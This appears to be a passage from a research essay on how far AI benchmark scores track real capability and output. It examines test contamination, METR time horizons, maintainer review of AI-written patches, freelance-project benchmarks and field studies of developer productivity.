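Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the estimated uncertainty in the difference between them. The index S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. On MATH-500, the top five scores ran from 98.2% to 99.2%. SE was about 3.4 points, which gives an R of 0.30 and an index of 0.92.

The uncertainty is that large because the formula uses the square root of the number of questions, which treats a 500-question test as if it had about 22. Akhtar and colleagues chose this to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. If the formula used all 500 questions, the index for MATH-500 would be about 0.14. When the study checked the effect of using the full number of questions, the order of the benchmarks changed little (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same saturation band, out of five bands.

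Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private tests. They conclude that keeping the questions secret isn't enough to stop scores from converging once developers know what kind of questions to expect.

The current version of *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) counts 56 public benchmarks and 4 private ones, while another copy counts 52 and 8. Both report the same result, but with so few private benchmarks, either version could easily have missed a real difference. If the index has a standard deviation of 0.3 within each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the group averages were about 0.43 apart with 4 private benchmarks, or about 0.32 apart with 8. For comparison, the average index was 0.51 for benchmarks less than two years old and 0.60 for those more than five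 years old.

A larger sample still wouldn't show whether progress is slower on private tests, because the index describes the top models at one moment. It would be the same whether they took six months or three years to reach their scores. A high index also doesn't mean that the scores are high. On LiveBench, which is updated regularly to limit contamination, the top models were within about a point of one another at roughly 79%.

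| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth model, in points | Saturation index |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | Regularly updated | 1.1 | 0.99 |
| MATH-500 | Fixed | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| LiveCodeBench | Regularly updated | 3.9 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | Fixed | 6.7 | 0.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Fixed | 11.4 | 0.22 |

The two updated benchmarks have higher indices than TruthfulQA, which is older and public. If memorization were the main reason top scores converge, we would expect them to have lower indices. But Akhtar and colleagues chose these five benchmarks to illustrate the index, and the benchmarks also differ in subject and difficulty.

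A more direct comparison uses public and private questions from the same benchmark. *GIM* (2026) introduces a test whose tasks combine several kinds of thinking, and estimates the ability of 47 model configurations twice, once from the public questions and once from the private ones. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.97 and were close to equal. Their closeness is more relevant to a forecaster than the correlation, since two sets of scores can correlate closely even if one rises faster than the other.

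The result is reassuring about those 47 configurations, but it may be weak evidence about contamination over time. If the public questions were first released with the paper, the tested models could not have trained on them. The comparison would then be a useful baseline for later models, which might do better on the public questions than on the private ones.

Leaks that help every model equally are also easy to miss, and Xiao and Cheng acknowledge that their audit of public leaderboards can't detect them. Researchers can detect such leaks with private questions, unless they estimate each question's difficulty from the same models' answers, because then a leaked question looks easy.

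### SWE-bench Verified against METR's own tasks

One comparison does show the pattern that growing inflation would produce. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons across 2024 models doubled every 70 days on the public SWE-bench Verified and every 143 days on METR's own tasks, or 5.2 and 2.6 times a year. If contamination caused the whole difference, the factor by which it inflated horizons on SWE-bench Verified would have grown more than sixfold in a year.

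Contamination doesn't explain the horizons of individual models well. It should make the newest models' horizons too long, but most of the discrepancy comes from Claude 3 Opus, an older, weaker model whose horizon was far shorter on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's tasks. This fits METR's explanation that the human time estimates were too short for easy tasks.

METR's timings suggest that this error is large enough to explain the faster doubling on SWE-bench Verified. Its contractors took four times as long on tasks that the benchmark's annotators had rated at one to four hours as on tasks rated at under 15 minutes, a difference of two doublings. If those ratings mean about two hours and 7.5 minutes, the annotators' estimates differ by a factor of 16, or four doublings. A horizon that doubles every 70 days by the annotators' estimates would then double every 140 days by the contractors'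 times, almost exactly METR's figure.

The close agreement is partly luck, because the timings cover only six tasks and 7.5 minutes is just the middle of the range. If the easy tasks' ratings meant 12 minutes instead, the corrected doubling time would be about 116 days, and SWE-bench Verified would still be rising faster than METR's tasks by about 0.6 doublings a year. Contamination could explain that difference, but so could other factors. The SWE-bench Verified trend used published scores, for example, and some of the gain may have come from better agent software.

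METR found a similar pattern in an experiment with its own code. Three problems that took the code's maintainers 5 minutes each took contractors 69 to 93 minutes. A fourth took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113. That is four times as long as the other problems for maintainers but only 1.2 to 1.6 times as long for contractors, although the contractor's fix earned only a quarter of the marks. This may be partly because newcomers need time to get started on any task. METR reviewed recordings of people doing its own 5-to-15-minute tasks and found that they spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

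The same experiment included a small test on problems no model could have memorized. METR took five recent issues from its private code, split one in two to make six tasks, and had maintainers grade the models' fixes. GPT-4o, the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, in order of release, averaged 0.06, 0.24 and 0.29 out of 1. Their success was roughly what METR's other tasks would predict, given how long the problems take contractors. The later models scored higher, but nearly all of their marks came from two of the six tasks, so the results can't give a reliable rate of improvement.

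Time estimates therefore explain the 2024 gap between the two trends better than contamination does. Contamination may matter more for later models, since the three models that reproduced SWE-bench Verified fixes in OpenAI's audit all came out after the period that METR compared.

### Nine benchmarks on one scale

In July 2025, METR extended the comparison to nine existing benchmarks by converting their scores to time horizons. In software, mathematics and science, horizons were doubling every two to six months. On METR's own tasks, the horizon had doubled about every four months since 2024, in the middle of that range.

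The range includes both fixed public tests, such as MATH, and LiveCodeBench, which continually adds new programming problems. LiveCodeBench was in the same fast-growing group as the others. If memorization were the main cause of growth, growth on LiveCodeBench should have been much slower, or absent. Still, LiveCodeBench guards against memorization only when testers score a model on problems newer than its training data, and even then a developer can train on older problems of the same kind.

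The slopes are too uncertain to show a moderate difference. Many of the benchmarks had no measured human times. Thomas Kwa, who wrote the analysis, timed himself on practice questions from MATH and estimated AIME times from the contest's time limit. METR found that its trends were fairly sensitive to such estimates.

Missing models can also change the slope of a trend. The earliest model in the LiveCodeBench data was Claude 3 Haiku, and METR thinks its larger sibling, Claude 3 Opus, would plausibly have done much better. A higher starting point would have made the trend less steep. METR's approximate AIME data had a similar gap in early 2024 and showed faster horizon growth than Epoch AI's more complete data.

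The measured trend also depends on how scores are converted into time horizons. For LiveCodeBench, METR had separate scores for easy, medium and hard problems, so it could estimate how sharply success falls as problems get longer. When it used only the overall score and assumed a typical rate of decline, the trend became steeper. With this approximation, the high score of OpenAI's o4-mini translated into a much longer horizon, whereas the detailed data showed only a somewhat longer one. A forecaster who used the detailed method for one test and the approximation for another could find a difference in slope that has nothing to do with contamination.

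### Hard tests can make progress look fast

Test makers often choose questions that current models get wrong. Kwa and colleagues cite HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam as examples, both filtered using the best models available. This keeps a new test useful for longer, but it also makes the first gains look larger than they are.

Suppose a model has a 25% chance of solving each of 1,000 candidate questions, and the test's creators keep only the 750 or so that it fails. The model starts with a score of zero on the finished test, but if it took the test again, it would score about 25% without having improved. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the rebound would usually be smaller. But a new model with different weaknesses could also gain an advantage, because the creators selected questions that target the old model's weaknesses.

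A cluster of questions at one level of difficulty can also produce a sudden rise. Esposito and Zhang model how well a question distinguishes between leading models as

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the capability of the leading models, and z, between 0 and 1, is how predictable the question has become through leaks or training aimed at the test. The function φ is largest when difficulty and capability are equal. If most questions on a test are slightly too hard for today's models, a modest improvement in c can bring many of them within reach at once. A test with a wider spread of difficulty would show the same improvement as a gradual rise.

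ARC-AGI shows how abrupt such a change can be. Each puzzle gives a model a few examples of coloured grids changing according to a rule, which the model has to apply to a new grid. The organizers keep some of the puzzles private. The conference slides by Akhtar and Reuel (2026), also titled *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, use the first version of ARC-AGI as an example of stagnation, in which top models cluster below a test's ceiling until a breakthrough separates them again. A forecaster would have measured much slower progress before the breakthrough than over a period that included it, but that difference wouldn't have been evidence about memorization on public tests.

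The successors, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, have new and harder tasks, so scores on the three versions don't form a single trend. METR also cautions that designers made some visual puzzles specifically to be harder for AI than for people. Such puzzles may not represent economically valuable work, so rapidly rising scores on them don't show that models are improving equally fast at that work.

Selection also matters across benchmarks. METR suggests that researchers may often build tests in areas where they expect progress soon. If they do, a collection of recent tests will show faster progress than a random sample of useful tasks would. This bias could hide growing score inflation on older public tests, because scores on newer private tests would also rise quickly, but for a different reason.

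### Who has seen a private test?

Some developers may have access to test problems that are hidden from the public. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems, most of them unpublished, but OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to many of the problems. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them, but it makes OpenAI's scores weaker evidence of progress on unseen problems than scores on a fully private test would be.

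The best check would be to score OpenAI's models separately on the problems it could see and the problems it couldn't, with both sets equally hard. If the gap between those scores grew from one model to the next, that would suggest the scores were increasingly inflated. Comparing OpenAI's models with those of developers who lacked access would help less, since some companies' models may be better at mathematics.

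Even a test that no developer has seen becomes more predictable with use. Its creators usually publish sample questions and explain the scoring, so developers can write or buy similar problems.

### How much growing inflation could these comparisons miss?

The evidence shows that memorizing more test answers is not the only reason scores are rising. If it were, time horizons on METR's own tasks would not have doubled every 143 days among 2024 models, and scores on LiveCodeBench would not have kept pace with those on older public tests. These comparisons end in 2025, so they can't rule out a later increase in memorization.

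METR's results are much less informative about moderate inflation. The doubling times it found range from two months, which is six doublings a year, to six months, which is two. Suppose the true horizon on a public test doubles every six months, and growing inflation adds another doubling a year. The measured doubling time would be four months, which is still within METR's range. Natural variation between benchmarks could easily hide an effect of that size.

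Inflation that grows by between half a doubling and one doubling a year would not produce a clear difference between public and resistant tests, but it would still matter for a forecast. In the earlier example, it would add three to eight months to the 15-month wait.

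## Does passing a benchmark mean the work would be accepted?

Most public and contamination-resistant benchmarks use automatic graders, which can pass work that a client or colleague would send back. Comparing the two kinds of benchmark can't reveal this error because both share it. A score on fresh, private tasks could therefore be free of benchmark inflation and still overstate how much usable work the model can do. Several groups have measured this error by asking people to judge work that a program had already graded.

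### Maintainers review AI patches

The tests in SWE-bench Verified check whether a patch (a proposed change to the code) fixes a known bug. In a real project, a maintainer also decides whether to merge the patch, which means adding it to the project's code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI patches covering 95 issues. (A PR, or pull request, is a request to merge a patch.)

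The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The maintainers reviewed them on GitHub, much as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They didn't have the automatic checks their projects usually run. Because nobody had asked the agents to write tests, the maintainers also ignored missing ones, which favoured the AI patches.

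Reviewers are inconsistent, so the maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this adjusted scale, acceptance rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated scores (standard error 2.7). Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

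Some of these patches had poor style or ignored the project's standards. Others didn't properly fix the bug or broke other parts of the code. The researchers also tried a more lenient threshold, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met that threshold, but the models' scores were still only about half their automated scores.

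The agents had one attempt at each issue, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. So METR doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable patches, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. The automated score overstates the quality of a first submission by 24 points.

The study also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. A review of 31 such patches found a valid fix for only one of 27 issues, but a sample this small could easily produce that result even if the true rate were one in ten. OpenAI's audit also found tests that reject correct fixes, so the real gap may be slightly smaller.

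### Why the trend is less certain than the gap

Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score. The table shows how this difference changes with the choice of models, project and adjustment. A positive figure in the third column means acceptance rose more slowly.

| Data | Average gap in points | Difference in yearly gain, in points | Standard error of that difference |
|---|---|---|---|
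| All five models | 24.2 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Models that led at release | 20.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest only | 43.1 | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| All models, no human baseline | 34.9 | 15.5 | 4.6 |

The average gap is about nine standard errors from zero and appears in all three projects, but the difference in yearly gain is less than two. Leaving out GPT-5, the only model that didn't lead when it came out, cuts that difference to 4.1 points a year. Its standard error is 12.1, so acceptance could have been rising anywhere from 20 points a year faster than the automated score to 28 points slower.

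Hundreds of reviews contribute to the average gap, but the trend depends on five models spanning little more than a year. The standard errors also understate the uncertainty about the trend because they don't account for the choice of models.

Without the human baseline, the difference in yearly gain is 15.5 points and looks much more certain. But the gap in points between the automated score and the acceptance rate can widen even if the quality of passing patches stays the same. If maintainers always accept 60% of passing patches, then when the automated score rises from 40% to 70%, acceptance rises from 24% to 42%, and the gap grows from 16 points to 28. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether the share of passing patches that maintainers accept is changing.

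### From acceptance to time horizons

An appendix to the study converts both sets of results into 50% time horizons, using the benchmark's estimates of how long each fix takes a person.

| Model | Horizon by automated tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
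| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

METR estimates that automated grading overstates Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon by roughly a factor of seven. It considers the gap in horizons robust but draws no conclusion about the trend. The 95% interval for the difference in doubling times runs from 158 months shorter under automated grading to 2 months longer.

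A simple model helps explain why these horizons are so noisy. Suppose maintainers accept a share k of the patches that pass, whatever the length of the task. The horizon by acceptance is then the task length at which k times the chance of passing equals one half. Using the logistic curve from METR's method, the automated horizon exceeds the horizon by acceptance by a factor of

R = (2k − 1)^(−1/β)

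With β at 0.86, as in the earlier example, R is 2.9 if maintainers accept 70% of passing patches, 6.5 if they accept 60%, and about 15 if they accept 55%. If they accept 50% or fewer, there is no task length at which the model's work is accepted half the time. So when the acceptance rate k is close to 50%, a few changed decisions can change the horizon a lot.

If k and β stay the same from one model generation to the next, so does R, and the grading gap delays a forecast by a fixed time. A sevenfold gap is 2.8 doublings, or about 11 months at three doublings a year. If k rises because newer models write cleaner code, the horizon measured by acceptance grows faster than the one measured by automated grading. A rise in k from 60% to 70% would add more than one doubling to the acceptance horizon.

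The eleven-month delay may also be an overestimate. The benchmark's time estimates are far too short for easy fixes. In METR's small set of timings, going from 3.9 to 120 minutes on the benchmark's scale is about five doublings, but the time contractors took doubled only twice. Converting to contractors' time reduces the factor of seven to about 2.2 and the delay to about four and a half months. The appendix also doesn't mention adjusting the horizons for the 68% baseline. Without that adjustment, the maintainers' inconsistency makes the models' horizons look shorter.

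### Did acceptance stop improving?

Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* uses the same data to argue that models made no progress in programming for over a year. It fits three patterns to the five acceptance rates, each time leaving out one model and predicting its rate from the others. A flat line had the lowest average squared error, at 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for a single step upward and 0.0129 for a rising line.

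These errors mean that the rising line typically misses by about 11 points and the flat one by about 10, a small difference with only five models. The method also puts a sloping line at a disadvantage, because the line has to extrapolate when the first or last model is left out. The flat line fits best, but it implies no improvement even between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where the maintainer study found a large increase. The reanalysis shows that the data can't establish steady growth in acceptance, but it doesn't show that acceptance has stagnated.

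Readers who replied to *Are LLMs not getting better?* on LessWrong objected that the five models were a mix of flagship and mid-range products. Several also reported a noticeable improvement with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Those impressions are weak evidence, but the reanalysis can't test them because the maintainers didn't review either model.

### METR's earlier checks

METR's *Research Update* (2025) found an even wider gap on harder tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues that had taken the maintainers of two large open-source projects an average of 1.3 hours each. It passed the human-written tests in 38% of runs (margin of error 19 points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge.

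All four passing patches lacked adequate tests, and three had poor documentation. With only four patches, a true acceptance rate of up to about one half is still plausible. The staff estimated that the passing patches needed an average of 26 minutes of further work, about a third of the average time the maintainers had originally taken. So a patch that isn't ready to merge can still save time.

In METR's earlier experiment with its own private code, the easiest issue for the maintainers was adding simple comments to ten files. It took them less than five minutes, but no agent completed it in about 30 runs. Maintainers spent an average of 3.5 minutes grading each run, so checking an agent's work would use up most of the time saved on a five-minute fix. The choice of reviewer also mattered, since maintainers' scores correlated with one another at about 0.9, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for outside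 contractors.

METR's researchers also tried to measure how far their tasks differ from real work by scoring each one on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether it involves a limited resource, a novel situation or real-time coordination. The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered the models' success rate by about 8 percentage points, after allowing for task length.

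Success on tasks under an hour nevertheless rose by about 40 points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both the messier and the tidier half of the tasks. The researchers found no sign of a plateau on messier tasks. But they chose the messiness features they expected to trouble the models of the time, so the ratings may suit later models less well. Applying the 8-point penalty to a research paper would mean extrapolating beyond every task they tested.

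The gap between automated scores and acceptance could still grow if developers keep training models heavily on automatically graded tasks. Because of this training, METR noted in January 2026, a benchmark made of such tasks would have to be more realistic than the developers' own tasks to avoid overstating real performance. But the 2025 comparison found that agents had also made partial progress on documentation and tests, so those skills may be improving at a similar pace from a lower starting point.

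### Grading and memorization need separate corrections

Suppose a model scores 70% on a public coding benchmark, six of those points come from memorized fixes, and maintainers accept half of the patches that pass. On fresh issues, the model would pass 64% and have patches accepted for 32%. Correcting only for memorization gives 64%, and correcting only for grading gives 35%. Subtracting both losses from 70% gives 29%, which is too low because it double-counts the memorized patches that maintainers would have rejected.

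The maintainer study corrects only for grading, not for memorization. Its issues are public, and a model that has memorized the original fix may submit a patch that maintainers like. Acceptance rates could therefore be lower on issues the model hasn't seen.

The 2025 comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of grading. METR hid the tests from the agent and excluded runs in which it had found the human fix online. The 38% pass rate on 1.3-hour issues was close to what the model's one-hour time horizon would predict, so these real issues were about as hard to pass as METR's own tasks. The rate fell to zero when people reviewed the patches. The model could still have remembered something from training, but that would have inflated the automated score and wouldn't explain why reviewers rejected the patches that passed.

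### Whole freelance projects

Private tasks judged by people address both problems. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) assembled 240 projects, mostly from freelancers' past work, including product designs, animations and architectural plans. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. They keep 230 private, and none of the project descriptions turn up in a web search. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

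Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard also lists 15.8% for Fable 5, though The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%. In log odds, the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% equals one from 50% to 88%. Neither memorized answers nor a lenient automatic grader can easily explain such rapid progress on this test.

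Part of the gain came from a more generous setup. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project, while the newer models had $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The newer models also had more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticized each draft until it approved the draft or the budget ran out. A forecaster interested in what AI systems can do should count better tools as progress, but larger budgets can't keep adding to the trend indefinitely.

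These results on freelance projects can't be converted into time horizons, because models do no worse on projects that take people longer. METR estimated a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, but the model completed only 4.2% of the freelance projects, even though half of them took people less than 11.5 hours. The two results are compatible because METR's tasks are mostly software and research, while many of the freelance projects involve design, video or 3D modelling.

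Results also depend on how much of a job the task includes. OpenAI's GDPval tests shorter pieces of work that many professions share, such as writing, web research and administration. Mazeika and colleagues describe models as already near human parity on GDPval when the best agent could complete only 2.5% of the freelance projects in their own benchmark. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both benchmarks to track real usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over whole professions. OpenAI claims in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement that the model leads on professional work. Even if that is true, it doesn't show whether the model can run a project from start to finish.

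### An automated judge that became less accurate

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its evaluators with an AI agent. It adjusted the agent's threshold until the agent's overall acceptance rate on four earlier systems matched the human rate of 3.3%, then used the agent to grade two newer models. The agent accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, the agent accepted 18.8% and the humans 8.3%.

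In log odds, the AI judge's ratings showed about twice as much improvement from the earlier systems to Opus 4.8 as people's ratings did. This error would make a trend too steep. The evidence covers only two new models, and the ratings matched closely on the earlier systems because of the calibration. The AI judge still ranked the systems nearly correctly (rank correlation 0.90), so the ranking did not reveal the error.

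One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how the judge could go wrong. The client wanted renders of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model it delivered was crude and untextured. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to notice. Center for AI Safety researchers think AI judges often fail at this kind of check because they struggle to operate the software. A forecaster who relies on an automated judge would therefore need people to regrade a sample of the work from each new generation of models.

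## Do benchmark gains show up in people's work and output?

Even acceptable AI work adds little to output if people spend as long directing and checking the AI as they would have spent doing the work themselves. Field studies measure the net effect on how fast people work or how much they produce. They can help show whether people benefit more from models with better benchmark scores, and whether output grows in proportion to those scores. These are separate questions because better models could help people more every year while output grew far more slowly than the scores.

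### A randomized trial with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran in early 2025 to find out whether AI tools speed up experts on code they know well. In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

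The developers' tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. Even afterwards, the developers believed AI had saved them 20% of their time.

Recordings, usage data and interviews suggested several reasons. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output. They also knew a lot about the projects that was not written down, so the AI could not use it. Becker and colleagues caution that AI might help considerably on new projects or unfamiliar code.

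They consider the slowdown some evidence that AI is less capable in practice than benchmarks suggest. But it is also compatible with METR's own time horizons being accurate. The trial's tasks took two hours on average, about twice Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon, so the model working alone would probably have failed most tasks of that length. People can easily lose time if they try a tool that usually fails and then have to redo the work.

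### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was a 4% cut, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include zero.

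The newer tools may have helped the returning developers more than the earlier tools did. Tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it in the first trial, but 18% less time for the returning developers, so the ratio of time with AI to time without it fell by about 31%. However, the 19% figure covers all 16 original developers, not just those who returned, and the two intervals overlap.

METR considers the new estimates unreliable and probably too low. More developers were unwilling to do half their tasks without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to report how long each task took.

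The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI probably helps most. Better models should make this problem worse, so repeating the trial every year could show little improvement even if the real benefit were growing quickly.

### Do people gain more from better models?

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to use one of 13 language models or no AI. Their tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included writing reports, testing hypotheses and making presentation slides. Access to a model raised base pay per minute, which depends on speed, by 81%, and raised expert grades for the work from 3.3 to 3.9 out of 7.

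Each additional year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8% (p ≈ 0.04). This may overstate the benefit of better models. Merali assigned people without AI the same date as a model released in November 2022, so part of the trend could reflect the difference between having AI and not having it.

A tenfold increase in training compute cut task time by about 6%, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero (p ≈ 0.31). The same was true of the 4.8% yearly improvement on tasks that required several steps with outside tools. Participants used a basic chatbot with limited access to tools, so the experiment may have understated what the models could do on those tasks. In an earlier experiment with 300 professional translators, Merali (2024) found that a tenfold increase in compute improved speed by 12.3% and raised grades.

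If the 8% estimate is right, halving the time these tasks take would require more than eight years of model progress. METR's time horizons double within months, but an AI that can complete longer tasks won't necessarily help a person finish a 26-minute task much faster.

The experiment also compared what models produced alone with what people produced using them. On the analytical tasks, the models' own grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in compute, and the best models scored above 6 out of 7. People without AI averaged 3.5, while those with AI averaged about 4.35 regardless of how much compute had gone into their model.

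Merali concludes that people using the strongest models made the output worse. They may also have written poorer prompts than those used to produce the AI-only answers. Either way, the models had improved at these tasks, but the quality of people's work had not. A forecaster who saw only the grades for work people did with AI would wrongly conclude that the models weren't improving.

### One company's attempt to double its output

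Organizations may also need months to benefit from AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit how much its developers could use AI.

By April 2026, active developers were each submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. He et al. attribute only part of this increase to AI. They compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to account for company-wide trends. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Estimates of the average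 effect over the whole period ranged from 14% to 42%, depending on the method.

A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and continued to grow with use. In a month-by-month analysis, output was 1.51 times its earlier level after three months and 1.99 times after nine. A study that ended after three months would have missed much of the gain.

Developers may have become better at using the tools, or the models may have improved. He and his colleagues tried to separate these explanations by looking for jumps in output after three Claude releases. They found as large a jump after a fake release date in August 2025 as after the real ones, so the data can't show how much each new model helped.

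Code review became a bottleneck. The company's total pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company shifted much of this work to AI reviewers. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received written human comments fell from about 39% to 21%.

AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from their first human review to merging. They didn't go through more rounds of review, but an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code.

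The number of merged pull requests could overstate the growth in useful output if lighter review let through worse code. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, but that measure misses many defects. The number could also understate what the AI tools could contribute if good code was waiting for review. The researchers treat their estimate as an upper bound for the industry in that period because the company was unusually well suited to adopting AI.

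### From code to finished software

Gains in writing code can shrink before a product is released. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Together, autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work independently raised commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%. But the number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and software releases by 30%.

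The study explains this pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work. With the study's estimates, a standard function of this kind is

Y = (0.75U^(−3) + 0.25H^(−3))^(−1/3)

Here U is the output of the previous stage, H is human work at the current stage, and Y is the current stage's output. All three equal 1 before AI. The exponent of −3 corresponds to the study's estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra output from one stage is a poor substitute for human work at the next.

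Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%, so U starts at 3.28. If human work doesn't change, Y is about 1.55, which means 55% more files edited. Using 1.55 as the next U gives 30% more commits, and repeating the calculation gives the rest of the predictions in the table, which are all percentage increases.

| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, predicted | Agents working alongside a developer, measured |
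|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228 | Starting value | 741 |
| Files edited | 51 | 55 | 187 |
| Commits | 36 | 30 | 109 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 19 | 65 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 13 | 26 |
| Releases | 10 | 9 | 20 |

In this model, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%. The number of finished products would therefore grow much more slowly than a benchmark score, even if the benchmark measured coding ability perfectly. The exact limit isn't reliable, because the model is highly simplified and treats every stage alike.

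The limit may also be temporary. Agents working alongside developers raised releases by 20%, which suggests they helped with later stages as well as writing code. If future agents take over more of the review and release process, output could accelerate even if the benchmark trend doesn't change.

Demirer and colleagues also found signs that better models help more. Among early users of Anthropic's Claude Code, the effect on commits rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out. Early autocomplete users in 2022, whose underlying model didn't change, showed no similar rise. They conclude that better models were the main cause, rather than users' practice. The fake release date in the company study is a reason for caution, since other changes in late 2025 could have raised output.

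The number of new apps grew in three of the four marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The new apps may have been worse, or people may not have found them yet.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Physical work can create bottlenecks that computer-based benchmarks don't include. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet either alone or with leading AI models. Over eight weeks, the participants worked on tasks that modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the participants with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

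So few people finished that the trial couldn't rule out a substantial benefit. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Pooling the results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely on a typical task (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also tended to get further through the steps.

AI made a much clearer difference on computer-based biology tests, where *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that it raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices in the laboratory may have struggled to ask the right questions or recognize wrong answers. That probably isn't the whole explanation, since the people who benefited on the computer-based tests were also novices.

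Physical skill may explain some of the difference. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, possibly because videos can demonstrate a technique. But the models also often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and a written test could detect those mistakes.

The trial has little bearing on forecasts of automated AI research, which happens mostly on computers. It is more relevant to forecasts of AI that can do most economically valuable work, because much of that work is physical.

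### Why heavy use doesn't validate a benchmark

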